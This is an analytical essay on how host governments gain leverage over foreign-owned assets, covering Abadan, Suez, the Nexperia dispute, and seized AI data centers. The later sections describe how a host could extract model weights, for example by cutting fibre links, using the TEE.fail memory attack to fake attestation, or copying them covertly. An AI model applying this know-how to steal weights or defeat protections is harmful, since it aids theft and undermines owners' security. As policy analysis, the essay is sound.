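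Britain might have got better terms if it had merged its project with the American one earlier. In October 1941 its research was more advanced, and President Roosevelt was asking to talk. British scientists who visited the United States in early 1942 could still see everything. By December 1942 Bush's committee had reviewed Britain's contributions and concluded that the United States could manage without them. Britain's position was weak because it had built so little. This differs from an obsolescing bargain, in which a company loses power after it has built a great deal in the host country.

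This argument has limits, because Roosevelt's letter only offered a conversation, and nobody knows what terms would have come out of it. Britain's influence also did not decline steadily. It won the veto in 1943, only eight months after the Americans had called its help dispensable. Churchill's friendship with Roosevelt mattered a lot, as did the need to keep an ally content during the war.

An earlier agreement would not have protected Britain from the McMahon Act either, because Congress in 1946 would have been just as unaware of a private agreement signed in 1941. Britain needed a treaty that Congress had approved, or a working plutonium plant in a country that would let it keep the output. Uranium ore gave Britain more lasting leverage than the MAUD report because the United States needed new supplies every year.

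### How far the precedent applies to AI

A middle-sized country with good AI researchers and too little electricity might consider a similar merger today, but it could lose its influence much faster than Britain did. Twenty-two months passed between Roosevelt's letter and the Quebec Agreement. A developer that releases a major model every six months, as Moonshot has done, would produce three or four generations in that time.

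The junior partner would have one advantage that Britain lacked, because a trained model, unlike a plutonium plant, can be copied across the Atlantic in a few hours. Britain could bring home only what its scientists remembered, which did not include Hanford. A country with a copy of the weights would not have to reconstruct the model. It would still need chips to run it and many more to train the next one, just as Britain had to build its own plants even though Penney could write down the bomb design.

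A copied AI model also loses its value sooner than knowledge of bomb design. What Penney learned in 1945 was still good enough for a bomb in 1952, but a seven-year-old AI model would be obsolete. Groves could not take back what Penney had learned, but the senior partner in an AI project might never hand over the weights, since it can let an ally use the model over a network and cut off access later.

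A clause on mutual consent would be harder to write for AI than for atomic bombs. Dropping a bomb is a single act that a president orders, and an ally can approve or refuse it. An AI model handles millions of requests a day, most of them harmless, so the partners would have to name the uses that required consent, such as cyberattacks. The junior partner would also need access to the model's usage records to check that none of those uses had gone ahead without consent.

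Commercial rights would also cause more trouble than they did in 1943, when Churchill could give them up because no atomic industry existed and his government owned the project. Leading AI developers already have customers, revenue and private shareholders. Those shareholders would expect payment before a prime minister gave their business to another country.

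## How Iran and Egypt nationalised Abadan and Suez, 1951–1956

Britain lost influence over the atomic bomb partly because it had built so little in North America. In the Middle East, its problem was that it had large investments that host governments could seize. A company majority-owned by the British government had spent four decades building Iran's oil industry, and Britain was the largest shareholder in the company that ran Egypt's Suez Canal. Iran nationalised the oil industry in 1951, and Egypt nationalised the canal company in 1956. Egypt kept the canal, but Iran could not sell its oil, and foreign companies were running the industry again by the end of 1954.

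### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the American economist Raymond Vernon explained why a foreign investor's bargaining position tends to weaken over time. Before a company builds anything, it can invest elsewhere, so the host government has to offer good terms. Once the company has built a refinery, it can't move it, and the host can demand a new deal. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

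Suppose a plant costs $100 million to build, earns $20 million a year and costs $5 million a year to run. The company won't build it unless it expects to get the $100 million back. But once it has spent the money, it does better to stay than to leave as long as it keeps any of the $15 million annual surplus. The host can therefore demand nearly all of that surplus, or seize the plant.

The company still has some power if it can withhold something the host needs, such as skilled staff or the ships that carry the product to customers. In *The obsolescing bargain model and oil*, Abdelrehim and Toms (2017) note that companies in many case studies kept their bargaining power and that few bargains became obsolete, then test the theory on Iran.

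### The refinery at Abadan and the dispute over profits

Abadan is an island on the Iranian side of the waterway that separates Iran from Iraq. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (AIOC), which later became BP, had built the world's largest refinery there. Time's *Iran's Oil* (1951) reports that the company's wells produced 700,000 barrels a day in 1950, about a tenth of world output, and that the company supplied a quarter of Britain's oil, including fuel for the Royal Navy. The History of Government blog's *What the Butler saw* (2022) calls the refinery Britain's biggest single overseas asset.

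The company operated under a 60-year concession signed in 1933. It paid Iran four shillings for each ton of oil, plus 20 percent of dividends to ordinary shareholders above a fixed amount. Iran had wanted simple terms because the previous royalty depended on profits, and it distrusted the company's calculation of them. But a fixed payment per ton did not rise with the price of oil, and the company decided how much to pay in dividends.

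Abdelrehim and Toms calculate that Iran's share of the profits fell from 41 percent in 1945 to 19 percent in 1950, while profits rose from £13.8 million to £83.6 million. The British government's share, including taxes, rose from 36 to 64 percent. As part of a policy of restraint at home, the government also told the company not to raise its dividend, which held down Iran's income.

Speller's *A Splutter of Musketry* (2003) gives a much higher profit for 1950, £170 million, of which the British government took 30 percent in tax. The two accounts must define profit differently, but both show that the British government received more than £50 million that year. Iran received about £16 million, or $45 million. Saudi Arabia received $112 million from its oil companies for a smaller output, about three times as much per ton.

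Iran asked to inspect the books of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (AIOC), and the company refused. In 1949 the company offered to raise royalties to a maximum of 30 percent. Before Iran's parliament had ratified the offer, the American company in Saudi Arabia agreed to split its profits equally with the Saudi government, and Iran would accept nothing less. The AIOC and the British government accepted an equal split only when it was too late. In March 1951 a supporter of nationalisation assassinated the Iranian prime minister, Ali Razmara. The nationalist leader Mohammed Mossadegh took office that spring, and the shah signed the nationalisation law on May 1.

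The years before the seizure fit Vernon's theory less well than the seizure itself. If the company had been losing power, Iran should have won better terms as the investment grew, but its share fell. The company was also reducing its dependence on Iran, where it spent only £59 million of its £188 million in capital expenditure between 1946 and 1950. Abdelrehim and Toms argue that the company defended its position so successfully that it left Iran no ordinary way to renegotiate, and that this helped cause the sudden break.

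### Why Britain did not use force in 1951

Clement Attlee's government considered military action from the start. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, thought "a splutter of musketry" would settle the matter, but the chiefs of staff wanted an infantry division, an additional infantry brigade and an armoured brigade to hold both the refinery and the inland oilfields. The first troops would take six to eight weeks to arrive, and the whole force at least four months.

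Britain had more than 400,000 soldiers, but it had large commitments in Germany, Korea and Malaya and could no longer call on the Indian Army. Iraq would let British troops use an airfield near Abadan only to protect British lives. The Americans objected to any clash with the forces of the existing Iranian government. In May the attorney general advised that Britain had "no right at all" to intervene without a United Nations resolution.

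By July 20 the armed forces had assembled enough ships and aircraft for Herbert Morrison, the foreign secretary, to tell the Cabinet that they could take and hold the island. But the island alone was of little use, because its crude oil came by pipeline from the inland fields and the company employed 70,000 Iranians alongside 4,500 Britons. Morrison suggested bringing in crude from Kuwait, but that would not have replaced the Iranian workers.

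On September 25 Iran gave the remaining British staff a week to leave. Two days later the Cabinet overruled Morrison, who still wanted to use force. Attlee cited American opposition and the risk of isolation at the United Nations. He added that neither the oilfields nor the refinery could operate without Iranian workers.

The cruiser HMS *Mauritius* took away the last British staff on October 3. *The Lessons of Abadan and Suez for British Foreign Policymakers* (Beck, 2006) puts their number at about 280, while Time's *Darkness in Abadan* puts it at 322.

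Rohan Butler, a Foreign Office historian, concluded in a secret 1962 study of the crisis that probably only force could have kept Britain in Abadan. He may have been right, but the chiefs of staff had doubted that even a successful invasion would restart production. They told ministers in 1951 that economic measures might achieve as much, mainly by denying Iran tankers and customers.

### How the embargo stopped Iran's exports

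Iran lost its oil exports before the British technicians left. In June 1951 it demanded that tanker captains sign receipts acknowledging that the oil belonged to the new national company. AIOC told them to refuse and withdrew the tankers. The refinery's storage tanks then filled up, and it had to shut down at the end of July. By September, exports had fallen to zero, according to Brew's *The Collapse Narrative* (2019).

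A 1951 American intelligence assessment, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, predicted that Iran would have trouble finding tankers and buyers even if it found technicians. The big oil companies controlled the world's tankers and had little interest in helping nationalisation succeed, because they had their own concessions to protect. Nineteen American companies worked through a government-backed committee to coordinate supplies. Between July 1951 and July 1953, Iran produced only about 20,000 barrels a day, roughly 3 percent of its earlier output.

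Iran's customers could get oil elsewhere because its neighbours could pump more. The CIA estimated that if the entire Middle East stopped producing, countries outside the Soviet bloc would have to cut consumption by about 10 percent. Iran was only one of the region's producers. By early 1952 the oil market had recovered.

The British also pursued the oil itself. In 1952 the Royal Navy escorted a tanker carrying Iranian oil into Aden, then a British colony, where the authorities held the cargo. Britain had frozen Iran's sterling as well.

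The embargo did not force Mossadegh to give in. He cut imports, encouraged other exports and printed money to cover the budget deficit. Two good harvests also helped, since agriculture made up about 80 percent of the economy. The CIA's *Iranian Developments* (1951) had warned that without oil sales Iran would probably fall under Communist domination within a few months, but two years later it had not. Brew thinks the economy might have managed without oil if Mossadegh had been able to keep the country politically stable.

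### The Court's judgment

Britain had taken the case to the International Court of Justice in May 1951. On July 22, 1952, the Court decided by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether Iran had broken the law. Its British president, Sir Arnold McNair, voted with the majority.

The International Court of Justice's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952) explains that the Court could hear a dispute only if both states had consented. Iran had consented to cases about treaties, which the Court interpreted to mean only treaties that Iran had accepted after ratifying its declaration of consent. Britain therefore had to base its case on one of these later treaties.

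Britain relied mainly on the 1933 concession, which had settled an earlier dispute over Iranian oil with the League of Nations' help. It argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty between the two governments. The Court disagreed because Britain had not signed the concession and had no rights or duties under it. In the earlier dispute, Britain had only taken up the complaint of one of its companies, as any state may do.

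Britain also invoked older agreements that entitled it to the same treatment as Iran's most favoured partners. Iran had promised Denmark, Switzerland and Turkey in the 1930s that it would treat their citizens according to international law. But Britain's agreements dated from 1857 and 1903, so the Court ruled that Britain could not rely on them either.

The British government owned most of the company and collected more from it than Iran did, but this made no legal difference to the contract. Britain would have needed its own treaty covering the concession.

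The judgment did not make Iran's oil easier to sell. The next day Churchill, now prime minister, told the Commons that Britain still considered the oil AIOC's property and would take "all practical steps" to stop Iran from selling it (Hansard, 1952).

### The 1953 coup and the consortium

On August 19, 1953, a coup organised and funded by the CIA and British intelligence overthrew Mossadegh. British officials had proposed one late in 1952, but President Truman's administration thought it too risky. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, gave up on negotiations and in April 1953 approved money for a coup.

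Historians still disagree about why the United States changed its mind. Some emphasise fear of communism, although Iran's Communist party, Tudeh, was probably too weak to take power. Others emphasise oil, but by 1953 none of the major companies needed Iran's. Brew argues that officials in Washington believed Iran would collapse without oil income and that Mossadegh would never agree to a deal. *Oil and the US Decision to Overthrow Mosaddeq* (2024) argues that Washington wanted both to fight communism and to control Iran's oil. Brew better explains the timing, since the fear of collapse grew in early 1953, while the market had long since replaced Iran's exports.

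The 1954 settlement left Iran as the formal owner of its oil industry but put a consortium of foreign companies in charge. The AIOC received 40 percent of the consortium, five American companies 8 percent each, Royal Dutch Shell 14 percent, and a French company 6 percent. Iran would get half the profits, as it had wanted in 1950. It also agreed to pay the AIOC £25 million in compensation over ten years, and the other members paid the AIOC far more for their shares.

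Britain thus recovered a large part of its investment, but not its monopoly, and it got back into Iran only with American help. American companies, which had held no stake in Iranian oil production before the crisis, now had as large a share of the consortium as the AIOC. Brew doubts that this was the purpose of the coup.

### From Abadan to the Suez Canal

In May 1951 Emanuel Shinwell, the British defence minister, warned that if Iran succeeded, Egypt might try to nationalise the Suez Canal. Within days of the evacuation from Abadan, Egypt denounced the 1936 treaty that let Britain keep troops in the Canal Zone. Butler considered this the gravest consequence of the withdrawal, though Egypt had been demanding for years that the troops leave.

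Some Conservatives concluded that Britain should have fought for Abadan. Onslow's *Battlelines for Suez* shows how the dispute helped to form the Suez Group, Conservative MPs who later pressed the government to confront Egypt. These MPs paid less attention to the chiefs' doubts about whether an army could make use of a refinery.

Britain had two separate interests in Egypt. One was the military base in the Canal Zone, with its airfields, workshops and huge stocks of equipment. The other was the Suez Canal Company, a private business headquartered in Paris that operated the canal and collected tolls. Britain had bought Egypt's shares in 1875 and still owned 44 percent of the company. By 1956 two-thirds of Europe's oil imports came through the canal, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Suez Crisis*.

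Britain and Egypt settled the future of the base in October 1954. British troops would leave within 20 months, and civilian contractors would look after the stores and workshops for seven years. Britain could bring its forces back if an outside power other than Israel attacked Turkey or a member of the Arab League. The agreement did not allow Britain to return over a dispute with Egypt itself.

The last British troops left in June 1956. About six weeks later, on July 26, President Gamal Abdel Nasser told a crowd of 100,000 in Alexandria that Egypt was nationalising the canal company. *Suez Crisis (1956–1957)* describes the announcement as a response to the American and British decision not to help pay for a dam at Aswan. Nasser offered shareholders the market price of their shares. He also said Egypt would use the canal's income, about $100 million a year, to build the dam.

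The company's concession had only 12 years left, and the canal would have passed to Egypt in 1968 anyway. The company had long since recovered the cost of digging the canal, and Egypt needed the company much less than it had in the 1860s, so Vernon's theory fits Suez better than Abadan.

### Running the canal without the company's pilots

The British government did not believe Egypt could run the canal on its own, according to the History of Government blog's *What's the context* (2016). It had some reason to worry, because pilots had to guide large ships along a narrow channel and most of the company's pilots were foreigners.

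At midnight on Friday, September 14, 93 pilots walked out. This left Egypt with 65, only 33 of them experienced on the canal, according to Time's *Nasser Reacts*. The company had encouraged its pilots to go, much as the AIOC had withdrawn its engineers. The remaining pilots worked longer hours while Egypt recruited and trained replacements, and ships kept moving.

The evidence for Egypt's success is strong, since traffic continued for the six weeks between the walkout and the invasion, and Egypt went on running the canal after it reopened in 1957. In May 1958 an opposition member of parliament told the Commons that more ships were using the canal than before the pilots left. The minister who replied did not dispute this, and said he knew of no British pilots who wanted their jobs back under Egyptian management (Hansard, 1958).

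The main British shipping association advised its members to keep paying tolls to the old canal company (Hansard, 1956). Egypt still let their ships through, which cost it some income but denied Britain an obvious excuse to intervene.

### The invasion and American pressure on the pound

Under a secret plan with Britain and France, Israel attacked Egypt on October 29, 1956. Britain and France then demanded that both sides withdraw from the canal, knowing that Egypt would refuse. They began bombing on October 31 and landed troops on November 5. When they agreed to a ceasefire on November 6, they held only the northern end of the canal.

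Britain had invaded partly to keep traffic moving through the canal, but Egypt sank ships in the channel, and the canal stayed closed until the following spring. For more than three months after the ceasefire, nothing larger than a salvage vessel could travel its full length.

The United States opposed the invasion and could quickly put financial pressure on Britain. The British government had promised to keep the pound at $2.80. When holders of pounds feared a devaluation and sold them, the Bank of England had to buy them with its dollar reserves. Those reserves fell by $57 million in September, $84 million in October and $279 million in November. Britain needed to borrow from the International Monetary Fund but could not expect to get the money without American support. The United States refused to help until Britain agreed to withdraw.

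The United States also used oil to put pressure on Britain and France. With the canal blocked and a major pipeline in Syria out of action, Western Europe needed American supplies. The United States had a committee of oil companies ready to organise them, as it had done for the shutdown in Iran, but Eisenhower kept the committee from acting until Britain and France had committed to leaving.

Historians disagree about how much financial pressure mattered in Britain's decision to cease fire on November 6. Egypt and Israel had already accepted a ceasefire in principle, the United Nations was demanding one, and the Soviet Union had made threats. The pound's weakness better explains the complete withdrawal that followed. Britain announced in early December that it would withdraw, and a week later the International Monetary Fund gave it access to $1.3 billion. The last British and French troops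 left on December 22.

### What Egypt paid, and what happened to the base

In July 1958 Egypt agreed to pay the canal company's shareholders 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, about $81 million, in instalments. The company kept its assets outside Egypt and became an investment business. The payment was less than Nasser had said the canal earned in a year, but the company's concession was due to expire in 1968 anyway.

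Britain did worse at the base. Egypt took over the stores and workshops that the civilian contractors had looked after, and on January 1, 1957, Nasser declared the 1954 agreement void. In a financial settlement of February 1959, Egypt agreed to pay £27.5 million for British private property it had seized. The two governments dropped their claims against each other, including Britain's for the military stores and Egypt's for war damage.

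The contractors had allowed Britain to keep its equipment in Egypt without keeping an army there. The arrangement depended on Egyptian goodwill, which Britain destroyed by invading.

### Why the results were so different

Iran took physical control of the Abadan refinery and Egypt of the Suez Canal, and both soon lost foreign specialists. Egypt replaced the canal pilots. Iran would probably have found enough engineers to keep some oil flowing, but it had no fleet of tankers and no large customers willing to defy the oil companies.

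Iran could earn nothing from oil exports until someone shipped and bought the oil, and refiners could buy from Kuwait instead at little extra cost. The Suez Canal's customers came in their own ships and had a poor alternative, since the voyage from the Persian Gulf to Britain was about 6,500 nautical miles through the canal and more than 11,000 around Africa. To judge whether a host can run an asset it seizes, analysts need to consider the whole business, including the parts outside its territory.

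American policy was the other main difference. In 1951 the United States opposed a British invasion of Iran, but American companies helped to replace the lost oil, and in 1953 the CIA helped to remove Mossadegh. Butler complained that a lack of effective American support had weakened Britain throughout the Abadan crisis. In 1956 the United States opposed the invasion of Egypt and went much further, withholding both money and oil from Britain.

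These causes are hard to separate with only two cases, because Iran could not sell its oil and ended up facing the United States as well as Britain, while Egypt could run the canal and had American pressure on its side. The sequence of events in Iran helps a little. The embargo stopped exports by September 1951, but almost two years later Mossadegh was still in power and Britain had recovered nothing. The foreign companies returned only after the United States joined the effort to overthrow him. Control of the tankers made the seizure unprofitable for Iran but was not enough to reverse it.

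Egypt might have lost the canal, even with pilots to run it, if Washington had supported the invasion. An occupying army could have brought back the company's staff, and ships would have had the same reasons to use the route. Egypt's ability to operate the canal mattered partly because it removed the best argument for the Americans to help Britain take it back.

### How common expropriation was, and why it declined

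Iran and Egypt were early examples of expropriation, which later became much more common. A database begun by the political scientist Stephen Kobrin, covering 79 developing countries, records 598 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1985. It counts all seizures in one industry in one country in a given year as a single act, so an act can include several companies.

Of more than 300 political regimes in those countries, 28 carried out 374 of the acts, or about 62 percent. An investor's risk therefore depended heavily on which government it faced, and an average for all developing countries would have been a poor guide.

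It is harder to say what made those governments different. Duncan notes in *Price or politics* (2006) that observers usually blame political and economic crises. In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor repeated an earlier study and found reason to doubt that unstable countries expropriate more. He suggests that economic performance may be a better explanation. Iran in 1951 fits either view, since its prime minister had been assassinated and it had a very strong financial grievance.

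Expropriations peaked in the mid-1970s and then became much rarer, partly because governments had already taken many of the oilfields and mines they wanted. They had also become better at taxing foreign companies, which gave them much of the income without having to run the business. In the 1980s, falling commodity prices made the remaining assets less attractive, and heavily indebted countries needed new foreign investment.

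Investment treaties later gave companies more protection. Many allow a foreign investor to take the host government to arbitration without asking its home government to bring a case. Sauvant and Wells argue in *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* that governments can no longer easily force investors to renegotiate, even when the original terms were far too generous. On this view, a host has to get the contract right at the start. Abdelrehim and Toms mention that host governments have become more cooperative, partly through international institutions.

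Hajzler, in *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments*, extended the count to 2006 and found that seizures had increased again since the mid-1990s, though they remained less common than in the 1970s. Mining and petroleum companies were still the most vulnerable.

Countries that seize foreign oil and mining assets can still attract new investment in those industries. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, describes repeated cycles of investment and seizure in countries such as Bolivia and Venezuela, and cites evidence that countries likely to expropriate attract more investment in natural resources relative to other sectors. Oil companies have to invest where the oil is, but an AI developer can build in many countries, so it has less reason to return to one that has seized its property.

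## What a host could seize from a data center, and the Nexperia case

Rich countries with independent courts also take control of foreign-owned companies. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government gave itself power over the decisions of Nexperia, a chip maker in Nijmegen that the Chinese electronics group Wingtech had bought in 2019. Nexperia's chips are cheap and simple, but cars contain hundreds of them. The government took no property and left the factories running, but within weeks the company had split in two, and its Chinese managers had stopped taking orders from headquarters.

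### Why the Dutch government intervened

The minister of economic affairs used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. The law firm Loyens & Loeff says no Dutch government had invoked it before. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the order could last up to a year and let the minister block or reverse any company decision that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business.

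The minister's stated reason was the conduct of Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses him of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. Loyens & Loeff add that Zhang owned this entity and that it had no connection to Nexperia.

American pressure was probably another reason. The US had put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and on the day of the Dutch order it extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed firms. US officials had warned the Dutch in June that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, according to court papers described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). The law firm Orrick concludes in *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in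 Action* (2026) that the order appears to have resulted from the American action. A Dutch court later found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues because he expected sanctions. American policy may therefore have prompted both his transfers and the order that stopped them.

The court took more from Wingtech than the minister did. On October 1, Nexperia's own executives asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles company disputes, to investigate the firm. Six days later the judges suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director, and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says this is not expropriation, because Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares and has only temporarily lost its voting majority. That distinction matters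 for compensation, but Wingtech can't run Nexperia without that majority.

### How each side cut off the other

Nexperia made many of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold unfinished chips, in Hamburg and Manchester and sent most of them to China for cutting, packaging and testing. In mid-2025 one plant in Dongguan accounted for about 70 percent of its finished output, according to S&P Global Mobility analyst Hazarika (2025). On October 4 China banned Nexperia's Chinese units and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts without a licence.

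Hazarika estimated that Nexperia had only about 5 percent of the world market for this type of simple car chip, and rivals sold equivalents. But a car maker has to test a substitute part before using it, and a car with one chip missing can't leave the factory. Transport Topics reported that Honda shut its plant in Mexico on October 28 and halved output in Canada. Honda expected to build 110,000 fewer vehicles and put the cost at about ¥150 billion ($969 million), according to Automotive Logistics' *Nexperia confirms ongoing supply chain disruption despite China’s relaxed export controls*.

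Nexperia's headquarters also withheld supplies, and stopped sending wafers to Dongguan on October 26. In *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, the head of the Chinese business, Zhang Qiuming, later recalled that systems went offline and data held abroad became inaccessible. Headquarters accused the Chinese managers of refusing to pay for wafers, opening unauthorised bank accounts and misappropriating the corporate seals, the stamps that make a document binding in China. It also denied that it had stopped all wafer shipments.

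The governments settled their part of the dispute quickly. On November 1 the United States and China announced that exports would resume, and Washington then suspended its ownership rule for a year. The Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19, after 50 days, although Nexperia still has to report transfers of technology and production equipment between its sites. The court's measures stayed in place, and the company remained split.

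By the end of 2026, each half of Nexperia had replaced much of what the other had withheld. The Chinese business began small-scale production on locally made wafers in March, about five months after the cut-off. Its managers said at a product launch that they had delivered more than 40 billion chips since the crisis began, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. The European side had installed capacity for around 55 billion chips a year in Malaysia and the Philippines by October, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $389 million, about three-quarters of its quarterly average in 2024, when it still had the Chinese units. It recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 (Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026)).

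The legal dispute is still growing. A Dongguan court has frozen Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, about $315 million, along with its stakes in Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026)). Nexperia is suing Wingtech and others in the Netherlands for about $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). On November 11, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop two of its claims in China and to let the court-appointed officials sound out new investors. Wingtech says it faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). Each court can mostly reach only property in its own country,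 so the physical division of the company has mattered more than either side's legal arguments.

### What the host would hold after seizing an AI site

If a host country seized a foreign-run AI data center, control would be divided differently than it was at Nexperia. The host would get nearly all the physical equipment, while the owner would keep the software accounts, the encryption keys and its other sites. The host's gain would depend on how much of the equipment worked without what the owner kept.

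A host that seized a data center could use the building and its power supply almost immediately. The owner could lock the software that monitors the cooling and electrical systems, but local engineers could probably replace it or run much of the equipment by hand. Transformers, cooling plant and grid connections last far longer than chips, and any later tenant could use them. If a local company is the landlord, as G42 is in Abu Dhabi, the host has these assets before any dispute begins.

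Chips account for most of a site's cost, and the owner would have limited control over them after a seizure. The owner can lock the host out of its management software within minutes and perhaps erase the machines' settings, but Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch. A host with capable engineers could wipe the servers, install free software and use copies of Nvidia's drivers that it already had. That might take weeks for a few racks and months for a cluster of 100,000 chips, though nobody has tried it at that scale.

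The host could then run open models. This would make a seized cluster more useful than the Abadan refinery was to Iran, which lacked technicians and, above all, tankers. A government can use computing power in its own ministries, army and companies without finding foreign buyers.

Withholding spare parts would hurt the host slowly. Large clusters break down often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and more than half came from the chips or their memory. But many such faults need only a restart. If 5 percent of the chips failed permanently each year and the host could buy no replacements, it would still have about 86 percent of them after three years, and it could strip broken racks for parts. Losing licences for newer chips would probably hurt the host more.

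Companies normally encrypt the data stored on their disks. If the data center's owner keeps the keys in another country, it can revoke access within minutes and leave the host with unreadable files. The owner also loses the data unless it has a copy elsewhere. Revoking the keys could be awkward if the files belong to the host's own hospitals or ministries, since the owner would be cutting off the public to punish the government. Some of those customers will hold their own keys, so the owner can't lock them out of a copy of their data.

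The same encryption protects a model's weights in storage. The weights of a running model are harder to protect because the chips need them decrypted to calculate. Ordinary memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so police who stormed a site and switched off the electricity would probably destroy the copy they wanted. They would do better to keep the machines running and cut the fibre links first, so that the owner could not shut them down remotely.

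The owner can prepare for a seizure by giving each machine a key that expires after, say, an hour unless a server abroad renews it. A host that cut the links would have up to an hour to extract the weights. But a severed undersea cable would also stop the renewals and shut down every customer's service. A longer interval would prevent most accidental shutdowns but give the host more time.

Some newer chips also keep data encrypted or isolated while they work on it, a technique called confidential computing. The owner's server sends the keys only after the machine supplies a signed report that it is running approved software. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected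 Intel and AMD processors and could fake the reports that Nvidia's protection relies on. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a host can get more easily than anyone else.

This kind of attack would work best while relations were still good. After an open seizure, the owner would stop sending keys, so a faked report would no longer obtain them. A host that wanted the model more than the building would therefore do better to copy it secretly and leave the data center open. Once the host had a readable copy, the owner could not revoke it, and could only release a better model and wait for the stolen one to become outdated.

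**Staff.** An owner can cancel a technician's passwords in minutes and fly its foreign employees home within days, if the host lets them leave. Local employees would mostly stay, and they know how the cooling works, where the spares are and which machines keep failing. The host could hire them or compel them to help. At Nexperia's Dongguan plant, the local managers already had the workers, the customers and the company seals. They mainly lacked wafers and access to the computer systems. An AI developer can limit this risk by having engineers run the models from abroad, but it would then have fewer people on site who would notice tampering.

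The owner would also try to move its work elsewhere. It could redirect customers' requests to another data center within minutes if it had spare machines there, but enough of them would be hard to find during a shortage. A training run could resume from its last saved copy. For a model with a trillion weights, that copy might be 14 terabytes, because it includes the training program's working records as well as the weights. A 100-gigabit-per-second link would send it abroad in about 19 minutes. A developer that saved a copy overseas every few hours would therefore lose less than a day's progress, plus the time it took to find another cluster.

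### Pressure short of seizure

A host that seizes a data center loses its tenant and frightens others. It can often get more of what it wants by leaving the owner in place and weakening the owner's position. The Nexperia case was closer to this than to Iran's seizure of the Abadan refinery, because the Dutch minister took only the power to block company decisions.

A government could cut a data center's power by ordering the grid operator to disconnect it, then blame a shortage. Backup generators typically have fuel for a day or two. If Stargate UAE's estimated capital cost is spread over five years, a week without power would waste about $145 million. The host would also lose the use of the site, so a power cut works better as a threat than as a lasting policy.

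Taxes are less visible. An extra tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on a gigawatt of computers would raise about $88 million a year, and the owner would almost certainly pay it because moving the machines would cost far more. Delayed permits would mainly affect tenants that still wanted to expand.

Court orders can take effect quickly. Wingtech lost control of Nexperia within a week of the executives' petition. A judge could also order an AI company to hand over a customer's files or keep a disputed service running. If the company refused, its local managers could face fines or arrest, even if the encryption keys were in California.

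The host could also demand a share of the computing time. A tenth of a one-gigawatt cluster for five years would be worth about $3.8 billion in capital costs alone. If Raymond Vernon's obsolescing bargain holds, an owner that has already paid for the machines will give up that share rather than leave.

Remote denial is a poor response to demands like these. Revoking the keys makes sense when the owner has already lost the site, but doing so over a tax or a tenth of the computing time would shut down the owner's own business. A threat to stop expanding is more believable, though it weakens once the site is complete. Washington could also delay the next chip licence, which would punish the host without shutting down the site.

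### Data embassies

Some governments try to settle these questions in advance with a data embassy, a data center that the host agrees to treat as under another state's jurisdiction. Estonia set up the first one, in Luxembourg. It had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, and it feared that a Russian invasion could destroy the computers holding its government records, most of which exist only in digital form. In June 2017 the two countries signed an agreement under which Estonia keeps backup copies of important databases, such as its population and land registers, on its own servers in a data center owned by the Luxembourg state.

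The Vienna Convention of 1961 protects the premises and archives of diplomatic missions. It does not address servers in a commercial building with no diplomats, so Estonia and Luxembourg wrote a separate treaty with similar protections. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian space without permission, and its courts may not order a search or seizure of what is there.

The arrangement suits Estonia partly because little depends on it from day to day. Estonia keeps the originals at home, the machines take up little space, and Luxembourg would gain almost nothing by seizing them. A careful owner of an AI cluster abroad would also keep copies of anything very important elsewhere, but the cluster would be worth billions of dollars as a working machine, so the host would have much more to gain from breaking its promise.

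Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to commercial computing. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would let a foreign government have a data center for its own use, governed by its own law. A company could also run a site under a foreign state's law if that state and Saudi Arabia agreed. A Saudi provider could store a customer's data under the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi courts would help enforce that state's orders. The UAE has pursued the idea through agreements with other governments. In February 2025, it and France announced an AI partnership that included "virtual data embassies" in both countries.

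In ordinary times, this kind of immunity would give an AI company legal grounds to refuse a Saudi or Emirati police request, and local judges a reason to reject a creditor's claim on the servers. Commercial sites need an explicit promise of immunity more than Estonia did, because courts in many countries deny foreign states immunity when they act as businesses. A treaty is also harder for the host to change than its own laws. The tenant would still have to obey its home state, so a Saudi customer of an American data embassy would gain no protection from American courts.

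An inviolability clause bars the host from entering the data center, but the host could still make the site useless unless the agreement also covers electricity, fibre links, visas and taxes. Immunity also does not bind other states. The supplier state could refuse to license more chips, and a rival could attack the site with missiles.

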